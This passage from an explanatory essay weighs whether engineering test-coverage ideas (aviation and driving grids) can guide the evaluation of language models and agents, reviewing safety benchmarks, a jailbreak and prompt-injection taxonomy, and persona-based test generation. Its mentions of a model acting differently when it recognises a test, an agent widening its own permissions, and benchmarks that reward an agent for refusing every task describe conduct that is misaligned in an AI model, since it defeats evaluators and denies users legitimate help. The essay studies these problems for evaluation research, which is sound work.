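# Can test coverage guide the evaluation of language models and general agents?

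## What test coverage is and what it assumes

Test coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions that a test suite has exercised. Engineers use it to judge how thoroughly they have tested software, cars and aircraft, and to find what they have not yet tried. In ordinary software, the conditions are usually parts of the program, such as its lines or branches, and a tool counts how many ran during the tests. That count is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input passes through the same arithmetic and a single test can execute nearly all the code. Engineers who put machine learning into safety-critical systems therefore tend to list the situations the system will meet and record how many they have tested.

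Researchers disagree about whether this reasoning can also guide the testing of language models and general agents. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. A general agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. An evaluation is a set of inputs or tasks with a rule for judging what the system does with them. People run evaluations hoping to learn how the system will behave outside them. Nobody has a list of everything users might type into a language model, so its inputs are harder to enumerate than the roads and weather a car encounters.

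### The operational design domain

In automated driving, the written description of those situations is called the operational design domain (ODD). *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, follows the engineering association SAE International in defining it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. An ODD can be very narrow. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The scenarios a vehicle may encounter depend on its ODD, as the standards association ASAM points out, so engineers have to describe the ODD before they choose tests.

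Guidance from the University of York asks developers to show that a vehicle operates safely within the conditions its ODD defines, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. Developers who cannot show enough safety may need to restrict the conditions further. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has proposed extending the ODD to general AI systems. The idea has a limit even within driving, because a level 5 vehicle can drive anywhere, and iTeh's *Road Vehicles*, a catalogue summary of a standard for specifying ODDs, lists its ODD as "unlimited".

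### From conditions to cells

To measure coverage of an ODD, engineers choose the factors that matter, divide each into a few values and list every combination. Suppose a car's ODD has 4 kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog, snow), 3 road types (motorway, country road, city street) and 3 light levels (day, dusk, night). Each combination is a cell, and the 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells are the denominator of the coverage percentage. If the test suite has put the car into 27 of these cells at least once, coverage is 27/36, or 75%.

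The 75% means only that somebody ran at least one test for 27 of the 36 combinations. You can't tell from it whether the car passed or which nine combinations are missing. Snow accounts for nine combinations (three road types times three light levels), so a team that tested everything except snow reports 75%, and so does a team whose nine gaps are scattered across the grid. The missing snow tests hardly matter for a fleet in Naples, but a fleet in Oslo drives in snow for much of the winter.

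The coverage figure also depends on how the team divides the grid. Adding a fourth factor, pedestrians present or absent, doubles the number of cells to 72. If the team ran one test per covered cell, its 27 tests now cover only 37.5% of the grid, although the car and the evidence are unchanged.

What people usually want to know is the residual risk, the chance and severity of harm that remain after testing and repair. Over a grid, one can write the expected harm per trip as

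R = Σ pᵢ × fᵢ × sᵢ

where pᵢ is how often real trips fall in cell i, fᵢ is the chance that the car fails there, and sᵢ is how bad the failure would be. Coverage supplies none of the three terms. It marks the cells for which somebody has at least one observation bearing on fᵢ, and one observation is not much: if tests are random draws from a cell, a single pass is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 95% in that cell.

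### Complete coverage in aviation

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects from firms that seek approval for machine learning in safety-related uses. The test data should cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness means that the data reach every part of the domain, and representativeness means that they do so in the right proportions. As one way to check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes (multidimensional cells) and counting the data points in each. It also asks for performance tests that cover all pairs of ODD parameters. This guidance is not legally binding, and EASA accepts that assessing completeness takes case-by-case expert judgement. Detailed specifications from November 2025 and a further issue of the concept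 paper from June 2026 were still proposals when EASA (2026) described them in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

EASA does not specify how to demonstrate completeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure and try it on VerticalCAS, a neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. They count coverage as sufficient only at 100%, although EASA's phrase "necessary level" seems to leave room for less. The network has five inputs, which they divide as follows.

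| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possible values | 9 |

An altitude bin is 30 feet deep, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Multiplied out, the bins give 55,296,000 cells.

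That is too many to test one by one, so most of the work goes into shrinking the denominator. Stefani and colleagues first collapse two inputs to a single bin each, which leaves 192,000 cells. They drop the previous advisory because it does not describe the geometry of an encounter, and the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flew level in their simulations. Then they remove combinations that cannot end in a conflict. A near miss here means coming within 100 feet vertically, and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the altitude gap is at most

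h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

At ten seconds the bound is about 633 feet, so the denominator excludes a cell in which the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart with ten seconds to go. From about 26 seconds upward, the denominator includes the full altitude range. It also excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 cells.

Some of these cuts are better justified than others. The altitude bound follows from kinematics, so it holds whatever the network advises, as long as the intruder flies level. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is harder to justify, because a faulty network could tell a descending aircraft to climb back towards the intruder, and the cell where it gave that advice would not be on the list. The largest cut, which removed 99.7% of the original cells, came from fixing two inputs that vary in real flight. Testing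 all of the remaining 76,416 cells would provide no evidence about how the network handles a climbing intruder.

The procedure also weights the grid by criticality, meaning how strongly a region of a factor affects safety. Critical regions get finer bins, so they contain more cells and need more tests. For example, an advisory is more useful when the pilot still has time to react than a fraction of a second before impact, so the earlier period should have finer time bins. In the case study, however, Stefani and colleagues hold criticality constant, so all bins of a given factor have the same width and the weighting remains untested.

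They then checked 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data against the grid. The data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. It covered 6,455 cells of the larger grid of 192,000, so the constraints removed more than two thirds of the cells that the simulations had reached. The low percentage does not measure the quality of the collision system, because nobody had designed those simulations with coverage in mind. The list of 74,415 missing cells is arguably more useful than the percentage, because engineers can turn those cells into new scenarios.

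Even a full grid can miss faults, because a cell counts as covered once a single data point falls in it. The team calls this coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety" and points to an older model of software faults by Jeffrey Voas. In that model, a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an output; covering a cell ensures only the first of these conditions.

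A follow-up paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), compares the proportion of data in each bin with a target distribution. Relative altitude alone had data in 89.65% of its bins, but the data clustered at altitude differences within about 500 feet, while the target distribution spread across 2,800 feet in either direction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, was 1.04, and the team treats 0.5 or more as a failure. A second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data "good". In a sister system that gives horizontal advice, the relative heading of the two aircraft filled 95% of its bins and failed on both measures. The target distributions were the engineers' own assumptions, so these results are more useful for illustrating the method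 than for assessing the dataset. Still, simulations of one system yielded coverage of about 90% for altitude alone and under 3% for altitude in combination with the other factors (the altitude ranges differ somewhat between the two papers), so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without knowing which bins or combinations it counts.

### Five assumptions behind the number

Despite these gaps, the collision grid is informative because aircraft encounters have several properties that conversations may lack. Its usefulness depends mainly on five assumptions, and the dispute over language models and agents is about whether those assumptions hold for open-ended systems.

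Test coverage assumes that someone can specify the domain. EASA treats a correct and complete operational design domain (ODD) as a prerequisite for good data, but concedes that nobody can codify every possible background in images. Engineers can divide altitude into bins, even though it takes infinitely many values, because they agree that it matters and know where its range ends. One could sort requests to a language model by language, length, topic, the user's purpose and the earlier conversation, but would have no reason to think that list of factors was complete. There is also no equivalent of a maximum climb rate to rule out impossible combinations. Stefani and colleagues exclude purely categorical factors, those without a natural order, from their procedure, and topic and purpose look like factors of that kind.

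Tests in the same cell also have to be similar enough that one can stand for the rest. Two encounters in the same VerticalCAS cell differ by at most 30 feet of relative altitude and one second of time, and the physics changes smoothly between them. The network's response may not change smoothly, however. Stefani and colleagues caution that nearby inputs can diverge in its internal representation. With text, it is hard to say which inputs are near each other. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" share most of their words but call for different answers.

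Another assumption concerns interaction strength, the number of factors that must combine to cause a failure. If the car in the 36-cell example fails only because of single conditions or pairs of them, such as fog at night, engineers can test 12 well-chosen cells instead of all 36, because those 12 contain every pair of values in the grid. EASA's request for all pairs of parameters makes most sense if failures need at most two factors. Such a suite could easily miss a failure that needs six particular circumstances at once, and an agent that has been working for hours has accumulated many more than six.

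Coverage also assumes that the conditions do not change in response to testing. This is true of fog, which is no more likely on roads that engineers did not test. But people who attack a language model look for untested wording, and a suite with 75% coverage leaves them nine cells to try. Developers may also train a model on tests they already know, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. EASA lists adversarial inputs as an additional set of test cases that do not derive from the system's requirements. That separation is reasonable for a cockpit instrument but harder to maintain for a chatbot that anyone can send messages to.

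Finally, test coverage assumes that someone or something can recognise a failure when it happens. In the collision study, the threshold is 100 feet, which a computer can check across millions of simulated encounters. An expert may need hours to decide whether a medical answer misleads its reader or whether an agent's change to a program hides a flaw, and two experts may disagree. If a team tests every cell of a grid, its coverage is 100% even if its human or automated judge overlooks the failures.

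## The case for covering an explicit list of risks

People can list what they don't want a language model to do, even though they can't list every input to it. A request for help with a weapon can take endless forms, in any language and at any point in a conversation, but the harm it could lead to stays much the same. Criminal codes and content policies already name many such harms. Evaluators who take this view therefore divide up the risks rather than the inputs. They write a risk taxonomy, an organized list of kinds of harm, failure or attack, and check whether anyone has tested each item.

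The main argument for such a list is that it exposes omissions. Suppose a team collects ten popular datasets of harmful requests. It can report how many requests a model refused, but it may never notice that none of the datasets covers fraud. If the team starts from a list with an entry for fraud, the gap is obvious. A shared list also lets several teams divide the work and compare results. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit association that publishes benchmarks, argues that a taxonomy should come before tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also argues that results from ad hoc testing are hard to defend.

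People who hold this view can claim only that a listed risk without a test is a known gap, which somebody can then fill. They need not believe that a system is safe once every listed risk has a test.

### HELM and the first coverage percentages

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to quantify the coverage of language model evaluation. They described each use of a model by its task, domain and language, for example answering questions about clinical notes in English. They found it difficult to derive a list of tasks from first principles, so they started from the subject areas of a 2022 computational linguistics conference. From the resulting taxonomy they chose 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity. They could measure 98 of the 112 pairs of scenario and measurement,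 or 87.5%.

They then ran 30 models under the same conditions. This raised the average model's coverage of the 16 scenarios from 17.9%, or about three scenarios, to 96.0%. It also made it possible to compare models that earlier research had tested on quite different things. For example, the original publications for two major models had no datasets in common.

The denominator, however, is a set of 16 scenarios that Liang and colleagues picked themselves, all of them in English and none of them interactive dialogue. The 96% measures how evenly they tested the models on those scenarios, not what share of real uses the scenarios represent. They tried to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, without testing every combination, and warned that they might miss important interactions, such as how well a model detects toxicity in text by marginalised groups. They also doubted that anyone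 could think of every task in advance, because new technology creates uses that nobody had considered. This is a bigger problem for a list of tasks than for a list of harms, because harms such as fraud and incitement are much older than chatbots.

### From a hazard to a grade

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons for general-purpose chatbots, is a good example of a test suite built from a list of harms. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, whose taxonomy has 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, five concern nonphysical harm, such as hate and breaches of privacy, and two depend on context. Sexual content, for instance, may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children.

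A written definition of each category separates acceptable from unacceptable answers and divides the category further. Nonviolent crime, for example, includes financial crime, which includes fraud, scams and money laundering. Contractors write 1,000 prompts per category, so the official test set has 12,000. MLCommons keeps this set secret and gives developers a similar one for practice. The prompts in each category come from two personas, or imaginary users. The "naive" one asks for harmful help directly, and the "knowledgeable" one understands a little about safeguards and supplies a misleading context. Twelve categories and two personas make 24 cells with about 500 prompts each, whereas Stefani and colleagues required only one data point per cell in their aircraft grid.

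The system under test answers the prompts, and a group of language models labels each answer as violating the definitions or not, with people checking a small share. The score S is the percentage of violating answers. To turn it into a grade, MLCommons divides S by the score of a reference system:

S* = S / S_ref

The reference is the second-best-scoring system among those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The last column below shows the case where the reference gives violating answers to 2% of the prompts.

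| Grade | Rule | Violating answers if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1% | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* at most 0.5 | 1% or less |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | from 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more |

So "Good" means about as safe, on these prompts, as a small open model. The overall grade also weights all 12 hazards equally, regardless of how often people ask about them or how bad the consequences would be. For example, a system with 120 violating answers out of 12,000 scores 1% and earns "Very Good", even if all 120 concern indiscriminate weapons and it fails 12% of the prompts in that category. AILuminate also reports a separate grade for each hazard, which would reveal this problem.

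### What a good grade does not show

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge limits to what a good grade shows. Each test is a single prompt and answer, so it provides no evidence about harm that develops over a long conversation. The list of hazards doesn't include bias or inaccurate medical advice. Under the category for specialised advice, an answer about medicine, law or finance passes if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. MLCommons tuned the automated judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many safe ones, and the resulting error band can span more than one grade.

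The most serious limit is probably that none of the personas is an expert attacker. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapted to one particular model would get unsafe answers at a substantially higher rate. In a pilot study for the project, the company PRISM Eval used an automated search to improve its prompts, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since built a separate jailbreak benchmark that keeps AILuminate's hazard taxonomy. None of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as on its ordinary safety rating. MLCommons considers the error rates of the draft jailbreak benchmark's judges too high for high-stakes decisions.

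In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmarks can mislead someone deciding whether to deploy a model. From the documentation of 26 benchmarks, they collected 57 failure modes and 196 ways to mitigate them. Their scoring method, BenchRisk, assigns each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, and a benchmark earns points for reducing either. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like could tune their model to it, a failure with severity 0.8. Restricting the number of runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk (severity times likelihood) falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

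Comprehensiveness was among the weakest of the five qualities that BenchRisk scores. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no mitigation for the risk that a task is defined too broadly for any reasonable degree of coverage. AILuminate had the highest average, 74 out of 100, but its lowest score was 51, for comprehensiveness. These numbers are rough because they rest on expert estimates. Five reviewers who separately scored one benchmark agreed only moderately, and some people worked on both BenchRisk and AILuminate. Still, McGregor and colleagues point out that a benchmark can become more comprehensive without any new tests if its makers claim less, a change that a coverage percentage hides. A test of "single requests for help with fraud, in English" can come much closer to covering its stated subject than a test of "safety" can.

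### An audit of 932 papers

Researchers can also take existing tests and check which items on a list they cover. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, did this for attacks on language models. The team, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to extract the attacks mentioned in 932 papers published between 2023 and early 2026. It included only attacks on a running model, not those that interfere with training. The team found 6,366 mentions and merged different names for the same attack, one of which had 29 names, leaving 2,521 distinct attacks.

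The taxonomy sorts these attacks into 507 leaves, the entries at its lowest level. Papers in the collection supplied at least one attack for 401 of these leaves. The team added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could try.

Each leaf then goes into one cell of a matrix with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets, adapted from STRIDE, an established list of threat types in software security. The columns are the defences that an attack gets past. The table gives the number of leaves in each cell, and the cells that the three main benchmarks test are in bold.

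| Target | Instruction priority | Alignment training | Input filtering | Text-only safety measures | Trust boundaries | Model architecture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Control of system and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 | 68 |
| Theft of information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 | 35 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

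HarmBench, which tests whether attacks can draw harmful output from a model, covers four cells in the top row, two of them only partially. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether outside material can hijack an agent that uses tools, and both cover the same two cells in the trust boundaries column. Together the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of 24 cells, or 25%. Iyer and colleagues then mapped three more public benchmarks, which added no new cells. None of the six covers any cell in the service disruption row or the model architecture column.

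Supporters of explicit lists hope for results like this. Iyer and colleagues concede that a concentration on harmful output was predictable, but the empty row is a more specific finding. One published attack in that row makes models produce up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text they process) while their answers stay correct. A benchmark that examines only the answers would record no failure. To fill the row, benchmark designers would need to measure cost and delay, which none of the six benchmarks does.

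Some empty cells are more urgent for some firms than for others. Many attacks in the architecture column require access to a model's internals, so a firm that offers its model only through a website can reasonably worry less about them than a firm that publishes its weights. Proprietary tests may also cover some of the gaps.

The audit also reveals a gap in the taxonomy. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test the theft of information across trust boundaries, but none of the 507 leaves falls in that cell. The leaf counts are somewhat uncertain, since a second language model chose the same cell for 80.5% of the 200 attacks it reclassified. The placement of the benchmarks is more reliable, because the team did it by hand from the benchmarks' documentation.

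### Why the same tests score 25% or 80%

The six covered cells contain 78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 leaves. Since 409 of 507 is 81%, the benchmarks that cover a quarter of the matrix also cover about four fifths of the taxonomy. The two figures differ because the tests cluster where researchers have described the most attacks. The top row alone holds 74% of all leaves. Other ways of counting give other results:

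| What one counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Cells, without partial coverage | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Leaves in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Leaves in covered cells, without partial coverage | 278 of 507 | 55% |
| Targets with at least one covered cell | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Defences with at least one covered cell | 5 of 6 | 83% |

Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure. They argue that the leaf count measures research attention rather than danger, since disruption of service may have only 27 leaves because few people have studied it. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't justify the cell count, which gives all 24 cells the same weight when there is no reason to believe they matter equally. Neither count includes how often attacks occur or how severe their consequences are, and estimating residual risk requires both.

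The 81% is also generous because a leaf counts as covered if any test falls in the same cell. HarmBench runs 18 attack methods, and its four cells hold 364 leaves. Even if each method belonged to a different leaf, HarmBench would test about 5% of them. Whether the other 95% would produce similar results depends on how well one test represents neighbouring leaves.

Splitting categories usually lowers the percentage of cells covered. If Iyer and colleagues divided disruption of service into two rows, the matrix would have 30 cells, still with 6 covered, and coverage would fall from 25% to 20%. They claim that splitting a row or column can only reduce the percentage. This is true if every cell splits into the same number of parts, k, because at most 6k of the 24k new cells are covered and coverage stays at 25% or falls. It isn't true of every split. If they divided the top row into two kinds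 of harmful output, and HarmBench tested both kinds in all four cells it covers in that row, coverage would rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%. A benchmark designer could therefore raise the percentage by subdividing whatever the benchmark already tests well.

The percentages change with how one divides or weights the matrix, but model architecture and disruption of service remain untested however one treats the rest of it. The empty categories are therefore a better guide for the next round of testing than any of the figures in the table.

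### Gaps inside covered categories

A category can also count as covered while the tests in it miss something important. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) maps 40 benchmarks onto ten kinds of risk. Nine of the ten were the main target of at least one benchmark, so a simple count would put coverage at 90%. The exception was robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when a task is rephrased and whether one error causes others. Seven benchmarks addressed robustness, but none as their main target.

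Li and colleagues then examined what the benchmarks in each category had in common, and found gaps even where the counts were high.

| Risk | Benchmarks with this main target | What they miss or barely test |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | Failures that cascade from one agent to another |
| Memory | 7 | Safety instructions lost when software condenses an agent's history |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | Deceptive behaviour in realistic deployments |
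| Privacy | 6 | Privacy in isolation from other risks |
| Effects on the environment | 3 | Harm outside simulated households |

Of the seven benchmarks in the memory category, six deal specifically with memory, and all six test deliberate attacks on it. But an agent's record of its own work eventually becomes too long for the model to process, and when the software shortens it, an instruction such as "confirm before acting" can disappear without any attack. Any agent that works for long enough will face this problem, and none of the 40 benchmarks tests for it. Someone who planned new tests by looking for the category with the fewest benchmarks would pass over memory, since only one category has more.

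The benchmarks also use similar methods. Thirty-four of the 40 run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and 24 measure only safety. An agent that refused every task would get a perfect score on many of those 24.

Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of benchmark matters by running 12 models on four benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. It was 0.10, no better than chance. This gives some support to explicit lists, because if a model's safety against one risk provides little information about its safety against another, evaluators need to test each risk separately.

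But two of the four benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, address the same risk, prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 100% of the time on AgentDojo and never on 50 cases from InjecAgent. Both benchmarks occupy the same two cells in the matrix of Iyer and colleagues, and either one would be enough to mark a cell as covered. A developer could therefore fill these cells with InjecAgent, which its model passes completely, even though the model fails every attack on AgentDojo.

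### Whether revision keeps the list up to date

One objection is that a list contains only the risks that somebody has already thought of. Supporters reply that they revise their lists. For example, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduces a second version of the company's taxonomy, which adds a category for failures of autonomous agents, such as an agent that widens its own permissions, and merges two older categories, prompt injection and jailbreaks. MLCommons planned regular updates to its jailbreak benchmark to include new attacks. Revising a list makes coverage harder to track over time, because each change to the categories also changes the denominator.

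The audit by Iyer and colleagues provides some evidence on whether revision can keep pace with new attacks. They report that the rate of novelty has settled at about 18% and conclude that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks genuinely extend the taxonomy. Taken at face value, this would be a mixed result for the list, because most new attacks would fit an existing entry but a steady minority would not.

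However, the 18% is closer to the share of attacks in a typical paper that the paper presents as its own inventions. It comes from 1,173 such claims among 6,366 mentions of attacks, and the other mentions refer to earlier work. A newly invented attack can still belong to an existing category. Iyer and colleagues reviewed the 161 entries that had not matched any leaf and found no new type of attack that lacked a category in the taxonomy. They also checked 26 relevant papers cited in an independent survey. Their collection was missing 18 of these papers, but the taxonomy already contained the techniques in all 18.

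This suggests that the broad categories are fairly stable, which the supporters' reply depends on. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team built the taxonomy from much the same literature that it then classified. Also, 60 of the leaves are catch-alls with ten or more distinct techniques each, and the largest holds 126. Almost anything new will fit into an entry that broad. A more demanding test, which Iyer and colleagues do not report, would be to freeze the list at the end of 2024 and try to place later attacks in it.

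A test suite can become outdated even when the list of risks it covers stays the same. Of the 1,173 claims of novelty, 616 come from papers published between July 2025 and April 2026. This is partly because the collection contains more papers from recent years, but a suite last revised in June 2025 would still predate more than half of the claimed inventions. If all of these newer attacks fit existing categories, the list would need no revision and the suite's coverage percentage would not change, even though the suite had tested none of them.

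## The case for using grids and generated tests to direct the search

A coverage percentage can help a team decide what to test next even if it provides almost no evidence about safety. Researchers who build automated test generators tend to take this view. They divide the possible tests into cells, have a language model write tests for each cell, and use the results to choose where to test next. They judge the grid by how many different failures it helps them find. The grid can therefore have cells of unequal importance and an incomplete list of factors, as long as it keeps the team from repeating the same test with superficial changes.

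The approach does depend on the tests in different cells really being different, and on something noticing when the system fails.

### Filling a grid of topics and personas

Suppose a team wants to test a chatbot that answers questions about health. The team lists ten topics, such as sleep, vaccines and the side effects of medicines, and eight personas, such as a retired nurse, the parent of a sick child and a teenager who writes in slang. Pairing each topic with each persona makes a grid of 80 cells. For each cell, the team gives a language model the topic and the persona and asks for five opening messages, which yields 400 tests. The same model can then play the persona for the rest of the conversation, and a judge, usually another model, scores the result.

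Coverage reaches 100% after this first round and stays there, so the pattern of scores across cells is a better guide to what to test next. If the chatbot does badly in six cells, the team can write fifty more tests for each, or split those cells to find out whether the medicine or the teenager's spelling causes the low scores.

Grids can be far larger than this. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a bank of 743,010 personas, mainly to produce training data. They combined 177 countries with 575 occupations to get 101,775 pairs, with about seven personas per pair. Each persona also has a writing style, with settings for capital letters, punctuation, emoji and typing errors. They added these styles because simulated users otherwise all write like one averaged person, in long, well-punctuated messages in a single language. A chatbot that passes its tests with such users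 may still misread a three-word message in lower case.

However, the tests in a cell may not match its label. Doan and colleagues had models rewrite about 1.24 million conversations in the voices of these personas. A judge model rated the original request as preserved in 96.6% of them, but the persona's style as present in only 67.1%. The models nearly always followed the emoji setting, yet barely shortened messages for personas who write briefly. A test suite built this way would appear to cover many cells whose messages are actually written in much the same average style.

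### Why a model asked for variety repeats itself

Asking a model for 400 varied tests without a grid would be simpler, but it would probably produce a few ideas repeated many times. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research on models trained on human preferences, in which 40 to 79% of the questions in one benchmark drew answers that all meant the same thing. Models also reuse character names in fiction, such as Elara and Elias.

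Much of the cause seems to lie in that preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to favour the more conventional answer even when both are equally correct, according to research that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews. The training then exaggerates the majority's taste, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves. In the standard set-up, if two answers were equally likely before training and a share p of people prefer the first, the trained model's odds of giving the first answer are

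odds = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. A common value is 0.1. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives that answer about 98% of the time. The other 40% of people have almost disappeared from its output.

A model may lose this variety without losing the knowledge behind it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes research in which models kept giving one answer when asked for a random draw, although they could correctly describe the distribution. So a model may be able to list twenty kinds of user in one reply but still return the same kind in twenty separate requests. This is a good reason to let ordinary code choose the cell and leave only the writing to the model. When Doan and colleagues had models choose an occupation to go with a country, the models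 kept choosing watchmakers and software engineers for Switzerland, so the researchers began to draw the occupation independently of the country.

Models often repeat themselves, but not always. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some datasets, vary their answers more than the people they imitate. A team therefore has to measure how varied its tests are and can't assume that they are either diverse or repetitive.

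### Spanning the possible users

Code can easily pick cells when the factors are countries and jobs, but this is harder when the relevant differences are attitudes and vary by product. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that produces a varied population for any setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London.

They aim to cover the range of possible users, which they call support coverage, instead of matching how common each kind of user is. They argue that rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures, and that a population in realistic proportions contains few such users. If one user in 1,000 believes that a chatbot is sending them secret messages, only about one in 40 realistic samples of 25 personas will include such a user.

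The program takes a description of the setting and a few axes, usually two or three, along which people may differ. It then works in two stages:

1. A language model writes a short description of each person, one after another, and decides where that person stands on every axis. This stage determines how varied the population is.
2. The model expands all the descriptions into full personas in parallel, adding background and specific traits. This stage mainly saves time.

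Paglieri and colleagues produced the final program by running AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best, for 500 rounds. To score a version, they had it produce 25 personas for a setting, and a model played each persona and answered a questionnaire on a five-point scale. They averaged each persona's answers for each axis to place it as a point in a space, then used six measures of how well the 25 points filled that space.

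| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the space that lies close to at least one persona |
| Convex hull volume | Size of the region that the outermost personas enclose |
| Mean distance | How far apart personas are on average |
| Minimum distance | Whether any two personas are near-duplicates |
| Dispersion | Size of the largest empty region |
| KL divergence | Departure from an evenly spread population |

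Paglieri and colleagues use several measures because a program can easily satisfy any single one. A few extreme personas can enclose a large region while leaving its middle empty. They compute coverage by scattering 10,000 random points through the space and counting those within a distance k of at least one persona. They set k so that an evenly spread population of the same size would cover 99% of the space.

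The table compares the best evolved program with four alternatives in two ways. The first comparison uses ten settings not used to develop the program. The second checks the programs against the answers 1,000 real people gave to the Big Five Inventory, a well-known personality questionnaire.

| Source of personas | Coverage in new settings | Coverage of real people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 82% | 62.9% |
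| Nemotron Personas, a dataset based on US demographics | 73% | 51.5% |
| A program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for high diversity | 65% | 54.1% |
| Concordia, which invents formative memories | 49% | 44.0% |
| A name and nothing else | 44% | 28.1% |

The evolved program produced this variety without absurd characters, since 98% of its personas fell within the range of the real answers. It also came closer to the real frequencies than the demographic dataset did, although it wasn't optimized to match them. But it still missed more than a third of the human range. The Big Five Inventory was also one of four templates for the questionnaires used in development, so it was an easier test than an unrelated questionnaire would have been.

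The coverage figure has the same weakness as the percentages for benchmarks. When the program produced 100 personas instead of 25, the region they enclosed nearly doubled, but coverage fell from 82% to 59%. The larger population was more varied but scored lower because k shrinks as the population grows, so each persona is counted as covering less of the space.

A more serious doubt concerns the questionnaire. One of the example personas from the best program describes its sense of threat from AI as "sky-high at 0.91". A model playing this character can answer questions about that threat by reading off the number, which shows little about how the character would behave in conversation. Paglieri and colleagues did try free conversation. After a simulated crash in which a distracted driver badly damaged their car, the evolved personas sometimes lost their tempers, while personas from the other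 sources stayed polite and cooperative. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes mostly from reading examples, and Paglieri and colleagues call the numerical measures for free text noisy. They also did not test whether a more varied population finds more failures in a chatbot, which is the main reason a tester would want a varied population.

### Keeping the strongest test in each cell

There is better evidence that a grid helps to find failures from work on quality-diversity search. This is a method from evolutionary computing that keeps the best example found in each cell, not only the best one overall. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought it to the safety testing of language models. Their grid crosses ten categories of risk with ten styles of request, and each of its 100 cells holds one test prompt. After filling the grid with a first set of prompts,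 the search repeats these steps:

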